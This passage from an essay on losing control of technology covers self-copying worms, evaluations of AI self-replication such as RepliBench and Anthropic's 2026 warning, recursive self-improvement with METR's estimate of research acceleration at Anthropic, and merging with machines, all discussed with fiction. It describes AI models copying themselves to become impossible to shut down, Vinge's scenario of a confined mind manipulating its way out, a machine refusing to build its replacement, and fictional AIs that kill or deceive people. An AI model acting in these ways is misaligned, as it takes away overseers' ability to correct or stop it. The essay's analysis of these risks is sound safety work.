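Someone who counted the machines for the first five hours couldn't tell which curve they were on. A limit doesn't guarantee safety either, because *K* may be more machines than people can live with. Slammer, a self-copying program that spread across the internet in January 2003, is a real example. David Moore and colleagues found that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and slowed after about three minutes because it had used up much of the network capacity it needed. Even so, it reached more than 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes, before anyone could respond, and disrupted flights and cash machines.

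Drexler later argued that manufacturing doesn't require free-living replicators. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix describe factories of tiny machines that stay in one place and use chemicals that don't occur in nature. Such a factory could produce a great deal, including parts for more factories, but it couldn't escape and multiply in the wild. Phoenix and Drexler wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous replicator. They accepted that somebody could build one on purpose, but thought it would be very difficult and that there would be little reason to try. The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that Drexler's molecular machines could work at all, and nobody has built one.

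Phoenix and Drexler's argument makes an accident in ordinary industry look unlikely. It is weaker for weapons, because an army far from its supplies would benefit from robots that find their own fuel and build their own replacements. Dick and the makers of *Horizon Zero Dawn* chose this military case. Phoenix and Drexler answered that other weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding, so they thought arms control mattered more than grey goo.

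### The worm at Xerox

A computer program needs hardly any material or energy to copy itself, so the limits on grey goo mostly don't apply to it. In John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), Nick Haflinger is on the run from a government that tracks people through a national computer network. He releases a self-copying program, a "tapeworm" that makes official secrets public and that nobody can remove without destroying the network. The worm is as uncontrollable as Dick's claws, but Brunner treats it as a liberation that takes control from the government and gives some to its citizens.

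Brunner's tapeworm gave its name to experimental programs at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, quote the novel twice and thank a colleague for pointing out its relevance during their first experiments. Programs that moved between computers already existed. In the early 1970s, a program called Creeper travelled around the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and a later version also copied itself. Another program, Reaper, found the copies and logged them out. Reaper was similar to Sheckley's Hawk but simpler. It could not learn, and there is no record that it targeted anything else.

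The Xerox worms did useful work on computers that otherwise sat idle at night. Each worm ran on several machines at once, and if it lost one, the remaining parts found another idle machine and copied the program to it. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another telephoned people to wake them up.

One night, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. In the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. When somebody restarted one, the worm soon took it over, and the machine crashed again. They suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new copy crashed at once and the worm kept searching for another computer to replace the one it had lost. They couldn't tell which machines were still spreading it, and some of the machines were behind locked doors.

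Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and had built an emergency stop into every worm. They used a separate program to send a signal that halted every running worm. About 100 dead machines remained around the building. Afterwards they added a "worm watcher" that could shrink or shut down any worm that grew too large. They never fully understood the instability, although they found that a break in the network could double a worm, because each half registered the other as lost and replaced it. After the early trials the worms behaved well, and one ran for more than a month.

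The stop worked partly because one organisation ran all the computers, and partly because the damage to the program had left the stop intact. As copies and errors increase, it becomes hard to rely on the stop remaining intact in every copy. If a stop signal reaches a million copies and one in 100,000 has inherited a fault that prevents it from responding, ten copies will keep running. If those ten double every hour, there will be a million copies again within 17 hours, none of which will respond to the signal.

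Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the internet in November 1988. It copied itself far faster than he had expected and brought down machines across the United States. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

### Can an AI model do it?

An AI model is a program too, so it could in principle run on any computer with enough power and memory. Copying a model doesn't improve it, but a model that spread on its own would be much harder to switch off than one that ran only in its developer's data centre.

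The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, which tests individual skills a model would need to replicate itself. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. The Institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete several stages in order without anyone noticing. They were better at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at the later ones, such as keeping access to a computer. The Institute had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate itself without being told to.

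A model that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks is much less likely to complete the whole process. If replication took four stages and the model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would finish 13% of the time. But it might be able to try repeatedly, and one success would leave two models trying. The UK AI Security Institute claims only that a model which fails the component tasks probably couldn't replicate itself, not that a model which passes them all could. The rise to 60% therefore makes the tests less reassuring, but it doesn't show that replication is possible in practice.

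Later work has tested more of the process at once. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Palisade Research found in 2026 that some models could copy themselves within a controlled network when instructed to, but an outside security expert noted that the researchers had deliberately made the test systems weak.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further on 12 October 2026 and warned that small models might be months away from spreading by themselves. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models struggled to complete the sequence in Anthropic's experiments, while some stronger ones managed it in simplified tests with some of the security removed. Anthropic expects small models to be capable of it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.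 It added that there would be no central point from which to shut such a model down.

Other specialists disagree about how much this matters. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thinks the possibility is worth considering but says nobody yet knows how likely it is. Martin's suspicion is fair, since a company that sells AI gains from making it sound powerful. But Anthropic gave its forecast a date, so others can check it soon.

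Sceptics also argue that the most capable AI models are too large to move around easily. Anyone watching a network is likely to notice one being copied, and few computers can run it. Smaller models are easier to hide and run, but so far they are less able to operate without help. A similar trade-off existed on Regis III, where the small machines won, but that took millions of years and nobody was trying to stop them.

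An AI agent may be able to copy itself without copying a model. *Personality self-replicators* considers agents like OpenClaw, which are defined by a few text files and run on a language model hosted elsewhere. These agents could spread by copying only the files. The essay compares them to computer viruses, which are also hard to eradicate, and warns that evolution could quickly make an outbreak worse, though it doesn't consider them a likely threat to humanity's existence. Their weakness is that they depend on a model they don't carry with them. If a company supplies that model, it can refuse their requests, provided it can distinguish them from those of ordinary customers.

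## Machines that improve themselves

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own ability to improve itself. This differs from self-replication, in which each copy can do only what the original could, unless a lucky error makes it better. Suppose a program that designs computer chips produces a faster one. If engineers run the program on that chip, it can design the next chip sooner, so the improvement has made further improvement easier. Putting the chip in a washing machine would be ordinary progress, because it would not speed up chip design.

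People used technology to improve technology long before AI, as when smiths used hammers to make better hammers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some definitions of the term would cover almost any technology, while others apply only once machines have taken over the whole process. They study self-sustaining acceleration instead, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computing power. Fictional machines that outgrow their makers overnight need something like this, because a new data centre can't be built that quickly.

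### Good's last invention

In 1951 Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of such ideas, traces the mechanism to 1959. That year the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one.

The best-known account of self-improving machines is Good (1966), an essay often dated 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell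 us how to keep it under control". According to Gizmodo, people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. They also leave out the essay's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The condition is less reassuring than it sounds, because people would be asking the machine how to control it. They could trust its answer only if it were docile, and in that case they would already have a good deal of control over it. They would also need every later machine to be docile. To use invented figures, if each machine had a 99% chance of making its successor as docile as itself, the chance of docility surviving 100 generations would be about 37%. A machine that designs better than people may also be better at passing on its docility, but people have to make the first one docile without its help.

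Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one to replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. That would still produce a better machine, but it would remove a useful check, because a machine that can't be sure its successor will share its goals has the same reason for caution as its makers.

Testing also becomes less useful when a machine keeps improving, because the results apply to a version that will soon be gone. A machine told to prevent accidents might pass one inspection and become able to confine people before the next.

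### Vinge's wall

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its most influential form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "the Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people's existing models of the world would no longer work. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had described the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be a tool of people than people are tools of rabbits.

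Vinge also doubted that people could keep the machine confined. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for ten years in about five minutes of the masters' time, and sooner or later some of the prisoner's "helpful advice" would lead to escape, because the masters' loop of sensing, deciding and acting is far too slow to prevent it.

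The example assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on its advice without checking it. They could also let it send only one message a day. It would then have more than 2,700 years to think between messages, but it couldn't work out by thinking alone what the masters had done that morning. Such limits would make the machine much less useful. Vinge makes the same complaint about building in rules like Asimov's, since he expects rules strict enough for safety to make the machine clearly less able.

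A faster mind is easier to imagine than a more intelligent one. Vinge calls a human-like mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman". He doubts that a dog's mind would reach any human insight, even if it ran for a thousand years. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human mind as a human mind differs from a dog's.

This is a practical problem for a novelist. An author can create a somewhat cleverer character by spending a week on a remark that the character makes in a second, but can't write down an idea that no human could have. Vinge says that writers who tried to work out what technology would do came to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future.

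Some writers end the story once the machine surpasses humans. In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that there is now, and kills the man who reaches for the switch.

Vinge's own novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) starts with such an event but shows it mostly from outside. Researchers revive something in an ancient archive by following recipes they find there. The narrator doubts at the start that even an omniscient viewpoint could describe it. Each hour is longer for the growing mind than all the time before, and the people there try to escape. Most of the book takes place in parts of the galaxy where the laws of nature prevent superhuman minds from working. Nothing in known physics supports this, but it lets Vinge tell an adventure story about characters readers can understand.

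In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), the American military builds a series of increasingly intelligent computers to plan its strategy, but the most advanced ones lose interest in war. One of them, Golem XIV, improves itself, then pauses its growth so that it can still communicate with people. It lectures to scientists on human nature and on its own. Because Golem simplifies its ideas for its audience, Lem could plausibly write its lectures without being as intelligent as it is. Golem eventually falls silent, and nobody knows why.

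The generals lose control of Golem just as Goethe's apprentice loses control of the broom, but nobody gets hurt. Lem assumes that a mind outgrows the purpose its makers gave it, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maximiser keeps its original purpose as it grows. If intelligence is compatible with any goal, as Bostrom holds, people can't rely on a war machine to turn to philosophy as Golem does.

*Eclipse Phase* (2009), a tabletop role-playing game, shows what its superintelligent machines did without portraying their thinking. It takes place ten years after self-improving military systems called the TITANs devastated Earth, killed most of humanity and disappeared. The players' characters search the ruins and argue about the TITANs' goals. Their theories don't have to show superhuman intelligence, because they come from survivors. In secrets meant for the person running the game, the rulebook blames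 much of the disaster on an alien virus that infected the TITANs, so even here self-improvement alone doesn't explain it.

Writers who keep the machines' minds offstage avoid having to portray them, but they also leave out how the machines improve and why they do it so quickly. Vinge mentions that Greg Bear had pictured the major changes happening within hours, while in Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) they take most of a century. Readers can't tell from the stories which pace is more plausible.

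### How fast could improvement go?

A simple equation shows what the choice depends on. Let *I* be a machine's ability to do the research that improves it, and suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*<sup>*r*</sup>

Here *k* sets the starting pace, and *r* measures how strongly a gain in ability speeds up further gains. The table starts from *I* = 1 with *k* = 0.5 per year.

| Years | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
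|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | unbounded |

When *r* is 0.5, ability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. When *r* is 1.5, the first doubling takes about 14 months and each later one takes only about 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. No real machine can become infinitely able, so the equation must fail before the four years are over, because some limit it ignores will take effect.

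Good shows that a better designer can make an even better one. This holds in all three columns, but only the last column is an explosion, so his argument doesn't determine the value of *r*.

The value of *r* is also hard to measure early enough to be useful. If *r* is 0.9, ability after four years is 6.2, and if *r* is 1.1, it is 9.3. A measurement error of a little over 20% would be enough to confuse the two cases. But after 20 years, ability is about 1,000 in the first case and unbounded in the second.

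Cunningham and colleagues treat progress as improvement in algorithms, the methods by which developers turn computing power into capable AI. They calculate *r* by adding two effects that better algorithms have on later research. The direct effect usually comes from using up the easy ideas. The indirect effect comes from making AI more capable, so that it finds further improvements. Suppose, using invented figures, that making algorithms 1% better changes the rate of discovery by 0.2% directly and makes AI 0.5% more capable. If a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 1.2%, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so *r* is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and progress slows down unless people keep adding resources. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 1.2% rises to 1.8%, *r* is 1.1 and progress can accelerate by itself.

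### What might hold it back

Experience in other industries suggests a low *r*. From farming to semiconductors, new ideas have become harder to find, so steady progress has required ever more research. Cunningham and colleagues put the direct effect well below 1 in such industries, and estimates for software are similar. The counterargument is that AI, unlike wheat, can do some of the research that improves it, so *r* could exceed 1 even though the easy ideas are running out.

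Research also involves a lot of waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose a project needs ten days of thought and ten days of running experiments. A machine that thinks ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 days to 11, and an infinitely fast one would still need 10. AI research needs many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest into experiments. Shortages of training data or human judgement could also slow progress.

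A clever machine might learn more from each experiment, and a company that earns more from better AI can buy more computers. But factories and power stations take time to build, so if hardware limits the machine's progress, it can't run away within hours. The need for human judgement may be a weaker obstacle than hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models.

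AI may also speed up some parts of the work but not others. If a program for running AI models already achieves half of the best possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect progress to come in spurts, accelerating for a while and then stalling until AI can help with whatever is holding it back.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that runaway self-improvement can be temporary. He uses a number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease, that compares how much each gain in capability helps later research with how much harder that research has become. Gains grow from one generation of AI to the next when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. The number can rise above 1 and later fall back because good ideas eventually run short.

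His model also limits the speed of a runaway. An improvement can't help with further research until developers have built and tested the system that contains it. If the number is 1.5 and each generation takes six months, gains can grow by at most half every six months, however many computers the developers buy. To match Bear's pace, a machine would have to rebuild and test itself within minutes.

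A more basic objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so no single *I* can grow. A machine may be very good at mathematics and poor at running a shop. Even for one skill, the shape of the growth curve depends on the scale used to measure it. A score that rises by ten points every year makes a straight line, but if each ten points stands for a doubling of ability, ability is growing exponentially. In a related point, Golem describes in one of its lectures levels of mind separated by gaps that no smooth growth can cross.

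Defenders of the equation can answer that *I* needs to cover only the skills used in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues show that those skills could accelerate while others, such as learning quickly in an unfamiliar setting, lag behind. This reply preserves the equation but weakens the conclusion, since Good's machine surpasses people at everything. A machine that is good only at AI research might still discover how to make a more general one, but that further step needs its own evidence.

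### Automated research in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that, according to Anthropic, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised. They also measure AI's share of the work, not how fast the work went. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and go no faster if that quarter had not been slowing the work down.

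Anthropic's public claims about speed were more modest. In August it said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In September the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

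METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, followed on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though they called that share very uncertain, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

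The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate the real gains because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

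Even a well-established doubling wouldn't show that *r* is above 1, because in the equation anything that doubles *k* also doubles the pace, but only once. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That looks like the effect of a new technique rather than a loop. METR's 80% is evidence that a loop exists, but it may be too weak to sustain itself. To find out, someone would have to measure whether each new generation of models speeds up research by more than the last one did.

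Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt at this in September. In their model, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch index makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers had since said that AI made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, below the threshold. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower. But the gain per point has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will soon reach 15%.

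In later self-reports, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. At 15% per point, productivity doubles in about five points. If the internal model scores less than five points above Mythos 5, these claims would put the loop over the threshold.

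Informal polls on Slack, the office chat program, would be weak evidence for that conclusion. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. The claims also seem inconsistent with METR's own estimate, since research that is 12 times as productive should be going more than twice as fast. Exaggeration and time spent waiting may each explain part of the gap. If staff work took up 55% of research time, making that work 12 times as fast would roughly double the overall pace.

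METR reported no sign of serious bottlenecks ahead. It said people were still directing the research and using AI mainly as an assistant, though it expected fully autonomous work to matter more soon. Mowshowitz notes that a twofold speed-up has come several months earlier than in the scenario *AI 2027*, and says full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that the growth of one short period will continue, which is disputed. Cunningham and one of his co-authors work at METR, so the two main studies aren't fully independent.

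Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, though secrecy also helps Anthropic commercially. But anyone who wants to control the pace of this research has to be able to measure it, and only Anthropic and a few visitors can currently do that.

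## Merging with machines: losing control by changing who decides

If machines improve until people can no longer check them, people could try to keep up by putting the technology into their bodies or moving their minds into computers. Pilsch's *Transhumanism* (2017) describes this as a change from "tool user to tool imbiber". It points out that in classic science fiction, people use marvellous machines but stay much as they are today.

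People can't easily stop using a tool that has become part of their body. A less obvious problem is that Chin and colleagues' definition of control assumes the person setting the goals stays the same, but a device in the brain could change what its owner wants. The owner might then achieve every goal without noticing that something else had chosen them.

### The argument for merging

1. Unaided people cannot oversee machines much abler than themselves.
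2. People could oversee them if they enhanced themselves with the same technology.
3. Enhanced people would keep their original goals and the right to decide.
4. Merging with machines therefore preserves human control.

Kurzweil makes a version of this argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to link brains to computers, and holds that the resulting civilisation will still be human because it will have grown out of people. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, said at its public launch in 2019 that AI would leave people behind even if it was benign, but that a fast enough connection would let them "go along for the ride". The third premise, however, requires people to be in control, and they could go along for the ride without controlling where it goes.

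The first premise is roughly right, although patients can check a doctor who knows more than they do by asking a second doctor, and people might use one AI to check another. The second premise depends on what the enhancement does. Musk has often said that the bottleneck is speed, because people type and talk slowly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to this kind of proposal that the eye already sends nearly 10 million bits a second to the brain, and that the hard part is making sense of them. An implant might deliver a 500-page safety report in a second, but its owner would still need days to understand it. For the second premise to be true, the implant would have to do much of the understanding itself, and then the third premise might be false.

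### Cells that improve their host

In Greg Bear's novel *Blood Music* (1985), the biologist Vergil Ulam secretly engineers some of his own white blood cells to think. His employer tells him to destroy them, so he injects them into himself to smuggle them out. His allergies go away, his eyesight improves and he loses weight. The cells then start rebuilding the rest of him, and discover a world outside his body. A friend kills him, but too late to stop the cells from spreading. They dissolve most of the people of North America into a living layer that covers the cities. They keep copies of the minds they absorb, and those minds seem fairly content.

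The cells correct Vergil's eyesight without asking him. He would have agreed, so at first he has no reason to complain, and by the time they do something he dislikes, he can't stop them. Like Vashti's contentment with the Machine, his approval of the early changes is poor evidence that he is in control. Kurzweil calls a merged civilisation human because it descends from humans. The cells are also human by descent, but that doesn't help Vergil control them.

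Kurzweil expects the machine part of a merged mind to outgrow the biological part. To use invented figures, if the two parts started out equal and the machine part doubled every year while the biological part stayed the same, the biological part would do about a thousandth of the thinking after ten years. It could still have the last word, but like a minister in charge of a large department, it would depend on the machine part to bring it the right questions.

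Musk answers this by suggesting that a digital layer could serve both the cortex and the limbic system, an older part of the brain that deals with emotions and drives. The cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system, yet it already spends a lot of its effort satisfying it. The comparison does show that the cleverer part of a mind need not take over. But the cortex and the limbic system share one body and die together, so neither can prosper at the other's expense, whereas a company that sells implants can do well while its customers do badly. The cortex also sometimes overrides the limbic system, as when people go on diets or take vows of celibacy.

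### Minds that other people can enter

Mamoru Oshii's film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), based on Masamune Shirow's manga, is set in 2029, when many people have computers in their brains. A rubbish collector believes he is hacking into his wife's mind to find out why she wants a divorce. The police tell him that he lives alone and has never had a wife or child. When he looks at the photograph he remembers as one of his daughter, she isn't in it. A hacker gave him the false memories to use him.

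The rubbish collector can observe, decide and act as well as ever. But he is pursuing the hacker's goal for reasons the hacker made up, so being more determined or intelligent would only make him more useful to the hacker.

The film's heroine, Major Kusanagi, has a body that is artificial apart from some of her brain, and it belongs to the government. She can resign from her police unit, but she would have to hand back her body and some of her memories. This gives the government so much power over her that it has little need to hack her. Near the end, a program that another part of the government built for espionage asks her to merge with it. She asks for a guarantee that she will still be herself, and it tells her there isn't one. She agrees anyway, though unlike the rubbish collector, she knows what she is risking.

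Current implants do much less than the film's, but their owners already depend on suppliers. More than 350 people received retinal implants that restored a little vision from the American company Second Sight. In 2022 the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that the company had stopped supporting the devices, leaving people with implants that nobody would repair. In 2017 American regulators announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because someone nearby could have sent them commands by radio. The fault is not known to have harmed anyone. Laws could require suppliers to fund repairs, and engineers could build implants that work without a network connection. These measures would protect owners' right to decide from outsiders, but not from changes in what the owners want.

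### Asking the person before the change

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) gives an example of such a change. The hero, Manfred Macx, does much of his thinking with a "metacortex", a cloud of software agents that Stross describes as being as much a part of Manfred as his brain. Manfred is getting divorced but still craves his wife. To make the divorce easier, the agents have spent weeks trying to cure him of this. When he dreams of her, electrodes in his brain make him feel revulsion and shame.

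If the agents are part of Manfred, he is doing what people do when they throw away an old lover's letters. But although he chose the divorce, Stross gives no sign that he chose the treatment. The agents seem to have worked out on their own that he would divorce more easily if he loved less. He might well agree once the treatment has worked, but by then it will have partly shaped his opinion.

Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a real case like this in 2004. A Dutch man of 62 with severe Parkinson's disease had electrodes in his brain. When the current was on, he could move well, but he was manic and had run into debt. When it was off, he was calm but bedridden. No setting gave him both mobility and calm. His doctors turned the current off, judged him competent to decide, and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

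Asking the patient while the device is off seems the right procedure, because the device can't influence his answer. He had also lived both of the lives on offer, so he understood them. Someone who merges with a much abler machine would lack this check. The argument's first premise is that unaided people can't judge such a machine's decisions, so they couldn't reliably judge those of their enhanced selves either. The enhanced selves might understand the decisions, but they can't give an independent opinion on whether their goals have changed. The most serious weakness of the third premise is that, whether or not the goals change, nobody would be in a good position to find out.

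Enhancing people in small steps would help. A person could try a modest implant for a month, turn it off for a week and compare. Whoever judged each step would then understand life both with and without the change. This protects people against sudden changes, but they could still fail to notice slow ones.

### Losing to people who merge further

Ordinary people fall behind in *Accelerando*, even though merging is also supposed to prevent that. Later in the novel, companies and group minds deep in the solar system adopt "Economics 2.0", which allocates resources better than any human-designed market. According to a guide for new arrivals on Saturn, nobody can truly take part in it without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". The beings who dominate this economy, whom the human characters call the Vile Offspring, take apart the inner planets to build computers. Refugees live in floating cities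 in Saturn's atmosphere, where food, housing and even monster trucks are free. The guide describes their society as richer than any the new arrivals will have heard of, but "a poverty-stricken backwater compared to its neighbors".

This resembles the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. On Earth it is turning into something worse, because the orbiting computers block so much sunlight that plants are dying. Marszalski observes in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* that people have always assumed an economy exists to meet the needs of biological human beings. Economics 2.0 no longer has that purpose, and its traders keep trading with one another whether or not any human being gets anything.

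Some characters in Stross's *Accelerando* merge with machines and still lose. Manfred's daughter Amber can copy her mind and rules a small kingdom near Jupiter, but she adopts Economics 2.0 late and goes broke. Manfred has left his body entirely and spends part of the book as a flock of pigeons, with no money left. Merging protects people from competition only if they merge at least as far as their competitors, and in the novel that means surgery to remove what they hoped to protect.

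The online essay *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* treats the novel *Accelerando* as a detailed picture of a future in which a balance of power keeps something like a normal economy running. It describes that future as unlikely but the novel's broad outline as fairly reasonable.

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom imagines minds that can copy themselves and hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs. The most efficient minds earn the most and make the most copies. Much of what people value, such as music, jokes, games and love, takes up time. It may have been worth the time in the past because it showed other people what someone was like, but minds that can inspect one another directly might not need such displays. In Bostrom's worst case, minds hand over so much of their thinking that none of them is conscious any more, while the economy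 stays active and keeps producing inventions.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 99% of minds make time for music and grow in number by 80% a year. The other 1% spend that time on work and double in number every year. The two groups are equal after about 44 years, and after a century the workers outnumber the music lovers by about 380 to 1, even though nobody has given up music or tried to abolish it. A tax that cut the workers' growth to 80% a year would have kept the proportions constant. Bostrom thinks that such a policy would need a "singleton", a single top-level authority that can enforce its decisions, which could be a world government or an AI. However, if a singleton makes a serious mistake, no rival can correct it.

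The outnumbered music lovers could still live on their savings, as landowners have often done, for as long as the workers respect their property. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects ordinary people to survive in roughly this way. He imagines a world run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains. Most ems are copies of a few hundred very productive people, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as its original. Because copies are easy to make, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Ordinary people no longer run the economy, but they live on their investments in it.

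The future in *The Age of Em* is similar to Bostrom's, but Hanson is much less alarmed by it. He says that ems reject many values people hold dear today, but are no stranger than people today would seem to their ancestors. He also says that most ems find it good to be an em. But employers would choose to copy people who like the work, so the ems' satisfaction is only weak evidence that the change was good. Their satisfaction still matters, because an em that enjoys its life is better off than one that doesn't, whatever the reason it enjoys it.

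Part of the disagreement is about values. In Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016), Hanson rates some possible futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gives 2 to a future where people never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the age of em. He takes off only 0.1 if biological humans die out a year after that. He insists that his book is about facts and that his own values shouldn't affect how readers judge it, which is fair. Readers can therefore accept all his forecasts and still call the result a disaster. Hanson's ems are recognisably people, with friendships and love affairs, so his book doesn't describe Bostrom's worst case. If cheaper programs without feelings later replaced the ems, the two men might disagree less.

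### Comfortable lives under greater minds

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), depict a society where people don't need to keep up with machines. The Culture is a rich interstellar society run by Minds, machines far more intelligent than any person. Its people are transhumanists in practice, since they live for centuries, change sex at will and produce drugs in their own glands. But most don't try to match the Minds, which look after them anyway.

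In *Look to Windward* (2000), fifty billion people live on Masaq', a huge artificial ring. They argue and vote about matters such as whether someone may build pylons and cable cars across a plain. An envoy arrives from a civilisation that suffered a civil war after the Culture secretly interfered in its politics. He has come to destroy the Mind that runs Masaq', and his superiors have hidden the plan from his own memory until he needs it. The Mind discovers the plan and stops him. The inhabitants play no part in either the interference or their own rescue.

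People in the Culture control much of their lives, and they can leave, which nobody can do in Asimov's world of the Machines. But they don't control the Minds. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds tricks the Culture into a war with a cruel species that they think needs to be stopped. Other Minds uncover the plot, but hardly any humans know about it. The Minds could also read people's thoughts, and they refrain mainly because other Minds despise those that do. People's freedom therefore depends on the Minds' restraint, which has been reliable so far.

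The Culture seems a better place to live than any other society in these novels. If such a society is possible, people can live well without merging with machines, and that life may be worth losing control of the largest decisions. But Banks assumes that the Minds are kind and mostly shows what follows from that. Someone who wanted to build a Culture would first have to work out how to get good behaviour from machines that people can't oversee, which is the problem that the argument for merging is meant to avoid.

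### What transhumanists reply

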